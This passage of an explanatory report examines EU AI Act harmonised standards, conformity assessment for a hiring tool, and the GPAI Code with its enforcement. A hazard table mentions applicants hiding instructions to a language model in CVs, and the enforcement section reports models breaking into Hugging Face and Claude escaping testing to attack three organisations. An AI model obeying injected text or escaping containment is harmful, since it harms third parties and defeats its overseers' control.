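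The presumption is also limited to the AI Act, so a company could follow every AI Act standard and still break data protection or equality law. The 2016 guidance rules out any presumption for requirements outside the legislation the standard supports, and it requires a separate assessment for each law.

Article 40 of the Act, in its 2024 wording, limits the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the section ending with Article 15, and the European Commission's draft of the 2025 request also stops at Article 15. Article 17 is in the next section, so an authority could argue that EN 18286 carries less legal weight than its citation suggests. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it requested the standard for Article 17 and then cited it. The argument may never matter in practice, because a regulator would have little reason to challenge a system that the Commission had endorsed.

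### How an authority can rebut it

The burden of disproving conformity lies with public authorities, as the European Commission notes, and they can meet it in more than one way.

The simplest way for an authority to rebut the presumption of conformity is to show that the company did not follow the standard in practice. Suppose a provider of hiring software has a written procedure for reporting serious incidents, but its staff have never used it and several incidents went unreported. If the authority can establish this from emails and customer complaints, the provider cannot rely on the presumption because it has not met the standard.

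The presumption is harder to rebut when the company has followed the standard correctly. The authority then has to explain what the law requires and where the standard falls short of it. That would be difficult for Article 9, because neither the Act nor the draft standard sets a limit on risk.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an authority that takes action against a non-compliant system must indicate whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard are a cause. Its government could then lodge a formal objection to the standard, so a problem with one product could lead to a correction for everyone who uses the standard.

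Under Article 82, authorities can also act without rebutting the presumption, by ordering a provider to deal with a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The presumption therefore protects a company against a finding that it broke the rules, but the company may still have to change its product or take it off the market.

### James Elliott and the legal status of standards

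The Court of Justice of the EU established the legal status of harmonised standards in a dispute about crushed stone. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had bought the stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The building cracked, and the builder blamed a mineral in the stone. The contract required the stone to meet a national version of a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had jurisdiction to interpret that harmonised standard.

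In October 2016 the Court answered that it did. Although a private body had written the standard and nobody was obliged to follow it, the Court treated it as part of EU law because EU legislation gave it legal effects once the Commission had published its reference. The Court relied heavily on the Commission's control over the process, from the original request to the decision to publish.

The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided, under national sales law, whether the stone was of merchantable quality. By the same reasoning, a provider of AI software probably could not defeat a customer's contract claim just by showing that it had followed a cited standard.

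After the ruling, the Commission began publishing references in the part of the Official Journal used for legislation instead of the part used for notices. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it listed this change among the steps it had taken since the ruling, along with the guidance on verification and its closer involvement in drafting. The Commission thus accepts that it must monitor the work in detail and confirm that the final text complies with the law.

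### Public.Resource.Org and access to standards

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, tested this principle by asking the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the bodies that sell them, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

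In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it. The judges pointed out that anyone challenging the presumption has to show either that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is deficient, which is impossible without reading the text. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure despite the commercial objections.

The ruling concerned requests for access to documents held by the European Commission. It did not abolish copyright in standards or require CEN and CENELEC to post them online, so their members can still sell copies. However, the Commission reads the ruling as requiring it to disclose a standard once it has cited it. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 but has not cited the draft standard on risk management. The reform proposed in October 2026 would go further and make standards that support EU law free to read.

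### Whether private bodies are making law

The two judgments strengthen Corporate Europe Observatory's argument that the people who write harmonised standards should follow the openness rules for law-making. The members of CEN and CENELEC are not accountable to voters. When they decide how a company should set limits on discrimination by hiring software, they affect people who had no vote on the text and who may have had to pay to read it before it was cited.

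In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that European institutions may not hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. A standards body exercises limited discretion when it turns a precise safety requirement into a test method, but much more when it decides what a phrase like "judged to be acceptable" means. The AI Act is therefore more exposed to a constitutional challenge on this ground than a law on lifts would be.

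The Commission replies that it keeps the final decision, because only citation gives a standard legal effect. On this view, the standards bodies only make a proposal, and the Commission, a public institution answerable to the Parliament and the courts, turns it into law.

The reply is persuasive about formal authority, and the Commission has shown that it will use its powers by restricting EN 18031 even though manufacturers were waiting for the standard, and by rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17. But being able to refuse a text gives the Commission less control than writing it would. By the time a standard reaches the Commission, experts have spent years on it, and a refusal would leave companies without legal certainty shortly before the rules apply. Officials will therefore be tempted to accept choices they would not have made. Taking part in the drafting groups reduces this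 problem because officials can object earlier, but they do so under the secrecy that the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to reduce.

The value of the final decision also depends on how thoroughly the Commission must review the standard, and the law on this is unsettled. The Commission might have to examine the whole standard for compatibility with EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, or only confirm that the standard fulfils the request. A duty to conduct the fuller examination would give the courts more to review and strengthen the Commission's answer to its critics. It would also take longer and require officials to decide for themselves how much interference with people's rights is acceptable, a question the Act left to the standards.

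## Applying the standards and showing conformity

A provider of high-risk AI can use two main documents. EN 18286 covers how the company runs its processes, and the draft prEN 18228 covers how it manages the risks of a particular system. A company that follows both will have a documented decision about every risk it has identified, but it will have set most of the risk limits itself.

The final version of EN 18286 is for sale. The fullest public text is the enquiry draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025, and some clauses may have changed since then.

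### What EN 18286 requires

The draft standard EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. Under EN 18286, a hiring tool that satisfies employers but breaks the AI Act's rules on data would be a poor-quality product.

*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. An auditor has to distinguish requirements, marked by "shall", from recommendations ("should") and possibilities ("can"), because a company may ignore the last two without losing the presumption of conformity.

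| Article 17(1) | Clause of the draft | What the provider must do | What it decides itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | 4.4, 9.3 | Set out how it will meet each legal requirement, and control changes to the system | Which methods to use |
| (d) Testing | 8.4 | Write test plans with reproducible conditions and limits for accepting the results | The limits |
| (f) Data | 8.5 | Define processes for collecting, labelling, storing and deleting data | How good the data must be |
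| (g) Risk management | 8.1 | Run a risk management system over the system's whole life | Whether to use prEN 18228 for it |
| (h) Monitoring | 9.4 | Track whether its safeguards work, using indicators and feedback | The indicators, and what counts as a breach |
| (i) Serious incidents | 9.5 | Report to the authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days | Whether a link between the system and the incident is plausible |
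| (m) Accountability | 5.3 | Give a specific role responsibility for approving risk control measures | Who holds the role |

The reporting deadlines are among the few numbers in the draft. Elsewhere it mostly asks for plans, procedures and records.

The clause on strategy matters most while other standards are missing. For each legal requirement, the provider can use a cited harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard, or its own technical solution. If it uses another standard or its own solution, it must justify that choice and provide objective evidence that it meets the requirement. EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard cited so far, so a company that follows it today still has to write its own justification for almost everything in Articles 9 to 15.

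The annex that links the draft to the law has two further limits. It covers the duty to include risk management only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, which EN 18286 cannot establish. It also leaves out Article 17(2), which lets providers scale their quality management to the size of the organisation. A start-up that adopts a scaled-down version therefore gets no presumption that its version is sufficient.

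### The companion drafts

EN 18286 leaves most of the technical detail to the other AI Act standards, such as those on risk management, datasets, bias and cybersecurity. More specialised texts, such as prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision and ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, sit below these.

EN 18286 refers to these drafts only as options, so the Commission could cite it before they were finished. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, on risk management, has one normative reference, to prEN 18229-1 on logging. The logging standard must therefore be final before the Commission cites prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC expects to publish the logging standard two months after prEN 18228, so this reference alone could delay the citation.

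The reference also gives the title of prEN 18229-1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but CEN-CENELEC now lists that part as covering only logging. If the risk management standard also depends on the material about transparency and human oversight, its drafters will have to refer to two more unfinished standards. They could avoid waiting for the unfinished standards by making the references informative, but the risk management standard would then be less complete.

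### Finding and estimating the risks of a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs and is built on another company's language model. Under prEN 18228, the company has to analyse both the software's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The purpose might be to suggest the order in which recruiters read applications. The company also has to plan for obvious misuse, such as a busy recruiter reading only the first twenty applications and rejecting everyone else.

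The draft then has the provider identify hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and trace how each could lead to harm. Annex A of the draft gives examples. For this tool, the first entries might look like this:

| Hazard | How it could lead to harm | Harm | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool learned from past decisions that favoured younger people | It ranks older applicants lower, and recruiters never read their applications | Age discrimination | Remove information that reveals age and retrain the tool |
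| The tool infers illness or pregnancy from gaps in a CV | The inference lowers the applicant's rank | Interference with privacy, and discrimination | Remove the gaps before ranking |
| Applicants hide instructions to the language model in their CVs | Less qualified people move to the top | Unequal treatment of the others | Strip out hidden text and test with manipulated CVs |
| The tool overlooks an expired forklift licence | The employer relies on the ranking and hires the driver | Injury to other workers | Flag missing licences and tell employers to check the originals |

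The definitions reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's draft make it harder to dismiss the less visible entries. Interfering with a fundamental right counts as harm even if the person suffers no detriment and never learns of it, so the company could not leave out the inference about pregnancy just because no applicant had complained. Vulnerable groups can include people whose livelihood depends on a system's decisions, and the draft mentions job loss as one temporary cause of vulnerability, so many applicants will fit the description.

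Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. For age discrimination, it could test the tool on 2,000 past applications, 400 of them from people aged 50 or over, chosen so that the two age groups are equally well qualified. Suppose the tool shortlists 320 of the 1,600 younger applicants (20%) and 60 of the 400 older ones (15%). Older applicants are then 0.75 times as likely to be shortlisted as younger ones. If the tool's customers receive 50,000 applications a year with the same mix of ages, about 500 fewer older people would be shortlisted than if the tool selected them at the younger applicants' rate.

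The estimate is quite uncertain because only 60 older applicants made the shortlist. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.58 to 0.97. Severity is even harder to quantify, and the draft does not require a number for it. Losing a place on one shortlist may be a minor setback, but an applicant whom the same tool ranks low at fifty employers could be out of work for a long time.

The people affected by an AI system may know about harms that the provider has not thought of. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 is inconsistent about consulting them. An example in the clause on validation calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about a recruitment tool. The clause itself says only that the provider "should consider" consultation, so a provider that consulted nobody could still meet the standard.

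### Choosing measures and judging what remains

The German electrical engineering association VDE sets out the order of measures in *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026). The provider first tries to make the design inherently safe, then adds protective measures, and relies on information and training only for the risks that remain. For the hiring tool, the provider would first retrain it on better data, then add a warning screen for recruiters, and finally add a paragraph to the manual.

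Article 9 already calls for design changes where technically feasible and controls for the risks that remain, so VDE understates the law when it credits the standard with this order and says that Article 9 sets no priorities. The standard makes the order easier to audit. An assessor can ask why a company chose a warning when it could have changed the design.

Suppose the company retrains its tool and repeats the test. The tool now shortlists 72 of the 400 older applicants (18%), while the rate for younger applicants stays at 20%. The ratio rises to 0.9, and the expected shortfall drops from 500 older people a year to 200. The company must decide whether that is acceptable, using criteria it has set under its own management's policy.

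Several criteria would be defensible, and they give different answers:

- **A measured ratio of at least 0.8.** The tool passes. US employment guidelines from 1978 use this figure as a rough sign of discrimination, but EU law has no equivalent number.
- **95% confidence that the true ratio is above 0.8.** The tool fails, because the interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.13. At the same shortlisting rates, the company would need about 1,540 older applicants in its test instead of 400, and four times as many younger ones.
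- **No measured difference at all.** The tool fails, although a gap this small could be due to chance.

The draft requires objective criteria and has an annex on the evidence for them, so a company could not simply write "low". But it sets no limits of its own, so the company could probably choose any of the three and still follow the standard.

The approach comes from medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard ISO 14971, also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and specifies no acceptable levels itself. It is a reasonable but imperfect precedent. The maker of an infusion pump can often compare the injuries the pump is expected to cause with the clinical benefit to the same patients. In recruitment, the employer gets most of the benefit and the rejected applicant bears the harm.

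The provider must also judge the overall residual risk, using a separate process in the draft. This means weighing 200 lost places on shortlists together with a small chance of a forklift accident and some loss of privacy, which have no common unit. The provider may sell the tool only if the overall risk is acceptable. It then describes the remaining risks in the instructions for use and keeps its analysis, test plans and decisions in the risk management file.

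### Monitoring the tool after sale

After the sale, the company no longer has access to much of the information it needs. Employers hold the data on who was shortlisted and hired, and a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked the applications. Under the draft of EN 18286, a provider that cannot detect problems without its customers' help must include monitoring requirements in the instructions if they are necessary to reduce risk. It must also use feedback from affected people. The company might ask each employer to report shortlisting rates by age group every quarter, and give applicants an address for complaints.

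The standard leaves the company to decide which result should trigger action. A threshold that is too strict would produce false alarms from employers with few applicants, and one that is too lenient could leave discrimination undetected for years. Pooling the figures from all customers would give a more reliable average, but it could hide one employer whose job adverts or settings make the tool perform much worse.

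If the tool discriminates illegally, that is likely to count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The enquiry draft gives providers 15 days to report such incidents once they have found a plausible causal link, and reserves the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure. But Article 73 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also applies a two-day deadline to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A company that sold a biased tool across Europe and relied on the draft's list could therefore miss the legal deadline. The final version may have corrected this.

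Updates are another difficulty, especially if the supplier of the language model changes it without much notice. The draft requires the company to control supplied components through its quality management system and to review the consequences of changes, including unintended ones. If a change affects compliance and the company did not plan for it in its original assessment, it counts as a substantial modification and the system needs a new conformity assessment. The company can avoid some repeat assessments by describing expected changes in advance, along with the tests and limits it will apply to them. The company would be wise to secure notice of model updates in its contract with the supplier.

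### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Before selling the tool, the company must establish that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers of hiring software carry out this assessment themselves. The company checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines the tool's technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

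The company assesses its own hiring tool whether or not it uses harmonised standards, and no outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. An authority can demand the documents later, and the enquiry draft of EN 18286 requires the company to write them for auditors and keep them available. Using harmonised standards only affects how much the company has to prove if an authority challenges its assessment.

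The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions, where the Act allows such uses. Providers of these systems can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that they meet the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for access to the training data, and carries out periodic audits.

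| System | If the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards | If it has |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit and most other listed uses | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Biometrics | Notified body | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Procedure in the law for that product | The same procedure, though some product laws then allow self-assessment |

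Common specifications can take the place of harmonised standards in the right-hand column. If the Commission attaches a restriction when it cites a standard, the provider of a biometric system needs a notified body's assessment for the restricted part.

The delay in the standards therefore hurts biometrics companies more than most others. Only EN 18286 has been cited, so they cannot yet use harmonised standards to show that their systems meet Articles 9 to 15. If that is still the case when the rules for listed uses begin to apply in December 2027, and there are no common specifications, every new biometric system in scope will need an outside assessment.

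Once the standards are available, some of the most sensitive systems the Act allows could go on sale with less outside scrutiny than before. The usual justification, that an agreed standard leaves an assessor little to decide, is convincing when the standard prescribes a test and a fixed limit. It is weaker for prEN 18228, because a provider assessing itself under that draft would also have written its own criteria for passing.

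### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies want to be certified by an outside body even when the law does not require it, often because their customers ask for it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is designed for such certification. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

Certification follows the usual pattern for management system standards. Auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, then visit or interview staff to see whether the system works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check the certifiers.

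ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on the general standard for certification bodies and covers the AI knowledge an audit team needs and how to calculate the length of an audit. The knowledge requirements should stop a certifier from sending someone who knows management systems but has never examined a machine learning project. The audit is still not a test of the company's models, so an auditor might confirm that the company measures bias and acts on the results without running the software.

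A buyer should also read the scope on the certificate. A company can certify one department or product line, so a certificate on its website may not cover the hiring tool.

Since the certificate gives no presumption of conformity, a certified company still has to close the gaps between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17. An annex to the enquiry draft of EN 18286 shows where they are by matching the draft's headings to those of ISO/IEC 42001. It lists no counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the chapter on operation and control, which contains the rules on suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 touches on some of these subjects, but a certificate is not evidence that a company could, for example, report an incident to the right authority within 15 days.

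Much of the rest overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, and the clauses on management responsibility and quality policy are adapted from it. In *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body BSI advises companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 to work from the mapping between their system and the Act's obligations.

The larger gap is that even a perfect audit of the company's management would not establish whether the tool itself shortlists older applicants fairly, keeps adequate logs, and allows a recruiter to override it sensibly. The provider still has to carry out the conformity assessment and sign the declaration. A certificate for EN 18286 would leave the same gap and the same duties, but the company would also have the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers.

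### Whether management system standards change outcomes

EN 18286 is too new for anyone to know whether it makes AI systems safer. Older management system standards offer some evidence. Researchers have compared workplaces certified to them with uncertified ones for decades, and the results are moderately encouraging. However, companies choose whether to seek certification, and better-run ones may be more likely to do so.

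The most relevant evidence concerns safety at work. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. It combined certification records with US government data on injuries. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. After accounting for this, the paper still estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by about 20%.

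ISO 9001 has shown weaker results on safety, which is not its main purpose. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched nearly 1,000 California companies that had adopted the standard with similar ones that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. A standard can therefore benefit the companies that adopt it without doing much to protect the people at risk.

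Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined the environmental management standard ISO 14001 in two studies of US facilities regulated under air pollution law. *Covenants with Weak Swords*, which covered more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that certified facilities also complied better with government regulations, which is particularly relevant to EN 18286 because that standard defines quality as compliance. Both studies tried to correct for differences between facilities that seek certification and those that don't, but neither could assign certificates at random, so selection may still explain some of the results.

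Some companies included in these averages adopt a standard mainly on paper. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found much ceremonial behaviour, in which organisations appeared to follow the standard while daily work changed little. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but it shows that an organisation can pass an audit without taking the standard seriously.

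The way companies pay their auditors may affect how truthfully the auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually choose and pay the firms that audit their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Certifiers of AI management systems are likewise chosen and paid by their clients. Notified bodies also charge the companies they assess, although public authorities supervise them.

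How far the positive results apply to AI depends largely on whether a company can see the harm and has a reason to prevent it. An employer notices when a worker breaks an arm, and usually pays for it through lost work and insurance. The provider of a hiring tool may never hear from the older applicants it ranked low, and its customers may be satisfied with the people they hired. A 20% reduction in injuries therefore gives little reason to expect a similar reduction in discrimination.

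Another difference is that the workplaces in these studies had outside auditors, while a provider of hiring software can follow EN 18286 and assess itself. But the provider faces legal duties and possible fines that a company with a voluntary certificate does not. Whether the threat of a fine makes up for the lack of an outside auditor will depend on how often authorities ask to see the provider's file.

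## What companies and regulators use while standards are missing

A provider of hiring software can so far rely on one cited standard, and a developer of a general-purpose model cannot rely on any. The AI Act and EU lawmaking offer four substitutes: a voluntary code, a later start date for the law, common specifications written by the Commission, and official guidance. European institutions have used all of these for the AI Act except common specifications, which are the only substitute that gives companies the same legal protection as a cited standard.

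| Stopgap | Who decides | Speed so far | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Independent experts draft it, and the Commission judges whether it is adequate | GPAI Code: about nine months | An accepted way to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity |
| Postponement | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Digital Omnibus: about eight months | More time before the duties apply |
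| Common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Not yet used for the AI Act | A presumption of conformity |
| Official guidance | The Commission | Varies, and some has been late | An indication of how the Commission reads the law |

### The legal role of the GPAI Code

Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

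Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that detail these duties. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

If the Commission doubts that a developer protects its model well enough against theft, the developer can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence. The Commission would find it awkward to reject measures it has called adequate. But without a presumption of conformity, neither the Commission nor a court has to start by assuming that the developer complied.

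The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, which is a binding decision on how to apply a law. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in July 2026, removed this power. According to its recitals, formal approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, after taking account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states.

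### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

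Other counts are higher. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 the following February. The Commission does not explain the difference. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but every company Euronews named is still on the list, so any that left were probably smaller.

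Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Providers that have not signed must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

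The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which is much faster than most standards committees work. However, a revision does not automatically bind anyone. The Office will invite the signatories to sign the new text, and a company that dislikes a stricter measure can decline.

### Filling the gaps in the Code

The Code leaves many details open, including how companies should express their forecasts of when they will reach a higher risk tier. A company may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it has to explain its assumptions. If one company forecast "2027 to 2029" and another a 60% chance by the end of 2027, the AI Office would struggle to tell which expected to reach the tier sooner.

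Signatories can discuss such problems in a taskforce that the AI Office set up in February 2026 and chairs. The taskforce is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. CADE, a civil society project, describes the fourth meeting, on 17 July, in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

A "marginal-risk clause" in a company's safety framework might let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak ones. For example, a company that has promised strong safeguards for any model that can help with serious cyberattacks might weaken them after such a release, on the grounds that its own model would add little to a danger that already exists. If several companies had such clauses, one careless release could lower the level of protection across the industry.

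The AI Office told signatories they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. That makes it harder for a company to treat a competitor's release as a routine excuse. But "exceptional" and "appropriate" are no easier to test than the wording of the Code. A standard could specify what evidence a company needs about the competitor's model and who must approve the change.

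The meeting also covered how information about a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, and what companies should publish about the software that collects their training data from websites.

The European Commission also publishes more detailed interpretations. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers Commitment 8, which requires companies to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. The Code distinguishes between overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report interprets these terms using the Code's wording, related law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns them into a checklist.

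An assessor could use the checklist much like the clauses of a standard. However, it is an interpretation published after most companies had signed, so a company could reasonably organise itself differently.

The AI Office has taken a similar approach to outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

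The taskforce's work is faster than drafting a standard, and the Commission publishes the taskforce's rules and member list, which is more than JTC 21 does. But the members are the companies that have to follow the Code, and the chair is the authority that enforces it. Consumer groups and developers that refused to sign are not members, although the taskforce's reading of the Code may influence how the Commission treats all developers.

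### Waiting to request standards for models

The Commission has decided to see how the Code works before it requests harmonised standards for general-purpose models. In November 2025, Bertuzzi reported this for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, and warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

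No request appears to have followed. The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* provides for requests on the duties for models "as applicable" and sets no deadline. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards without undue delay, but those standards are for companies that have to meet both the high-risk rules and other product laws.

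The 2030 estimate now looks optimistic. EN 18286, on quality management, took almost 41 months from the Commission's request to citation. If the Commission requested a standard for models on 1 January 2027 and the work took as long, citation would come in late May 2030. If it took the European average of about six years, which includes preparing the request, citation would come around the start of 2033.

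There are good reasons to wait before drafting a standard. Methods for testing models are still unsettled, so a standard drafted now might be out of date by publication. The AI Office will learn from signatories' reports which of the Code's measures work, and it can revise the Code sooner than a committee could revise a standard. A new project would also compete with the unfinished high-risk standards for experienced drafters.

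The case against waiting is that the Commission could test the Code and prepare a standard at the same time, starting from the safety chapter. Waiting also leaves companies without a presumption of conformity while the Commission can fine them. Companies can withdraw from the Code or refuse to sign an update, so its influence depends on their consent.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools". Until a standards body sets these standards, each company has to decide for itself which protocols and tools qualify.

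The case for waiting is strong for limits on dangerous behaviour but much weaker for procedures, such as how to report an incident or record an evaluation. The Commission could request a narrow standard for procedures now and leave the limits for later. If the work took until 2030, the committee could also draw on several years of experience with the Code.

### Enforcement with the Code as the yardstick

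Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their annual turnover. It prepared for this on 20 July by adopting *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out detailed procedures for certain cases. According to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026), OpenAI prepared by setting out how its practices match the Code.

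The first serious test of these powers may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October the Commission asked both companies for information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

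On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Investigators could use the Code to check whether each company had followed its own safety framework and how it had assessed the risk of losing control of a model. Some of the Code's deadlines are also precise, such as the five days a company has to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

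Other parts of an investigation would be much less certain. The company wrote its own framework and chose its own risk tiers, so it might have followed the framework and still let a model escape. The Commission would then have to argue that the framework was inadequate. If a standard specified how to isolate a model during tests, the Commission could compare the test environment with the requirements.

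A breach of the Code is also not automatically a breach of the law. The Commission can fine a company only if the company has infringed the Act or obstructed the Commission's work. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents.

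The companies can argue that the exclusion covers an escape during testing. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In support, the Commission can point out that the duty to manage systemic risk is meant to cover a model's whole life. In its July 2025 guidelines, it took the view that a model's life begins with the main training run.

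Both readings are plausible. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on the market and the company was only testing a new use of it. If the courts sided with the companies, the Code would contain promises about testing before release that the Commission could not enforce with fines.

The Commission would also find it harder to make a case against a developer that had not signed the code. It could not point to broken commitments, so it would have to argue directly from words in the Act such as "adequate".

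Critics doubt that the Commission can check what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, summarised by Uuk, points out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls for the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and evaluation results. The Commission had already faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. More staff would help with both problems, but officials would still lack an agreed method for deciding whether an evaluation was good enough.

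### The code on marking AI-generated content

The Commission has also used a code for Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The article also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. The first draft of the marking code, from December 2025, combined several techniques, including metadata and invisible watermarks, because none of them is reliable enough by itself.

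The marking duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market, the Commission had proposed a six-month delay, and the technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for a further six months. Parliament and Council allowed a four-month delay, which gave providers of those systems until 2 December 2026.

The marking code has the same limited legal effect as the GPAI Code. If the Commission finds the marking code inadequate, it may write common rules itself. Article 40 creates a presumption of conformity only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so under the present law even a good European standard on watermarking would not give companies that presumption under Article 50. Unlike the GPAI Code, the marking code may therefore remain the main reference permanently.

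### Postponing the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems have no equivalent of the GPAI Code. When it became clear that the standards would not be ready by August 2026, the Commission proposed to delay the rules and make the new dates depend on when the standards were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the proposal. Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but set fixed dates instead.

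| Type of system | Original date | Commission's proposal of November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
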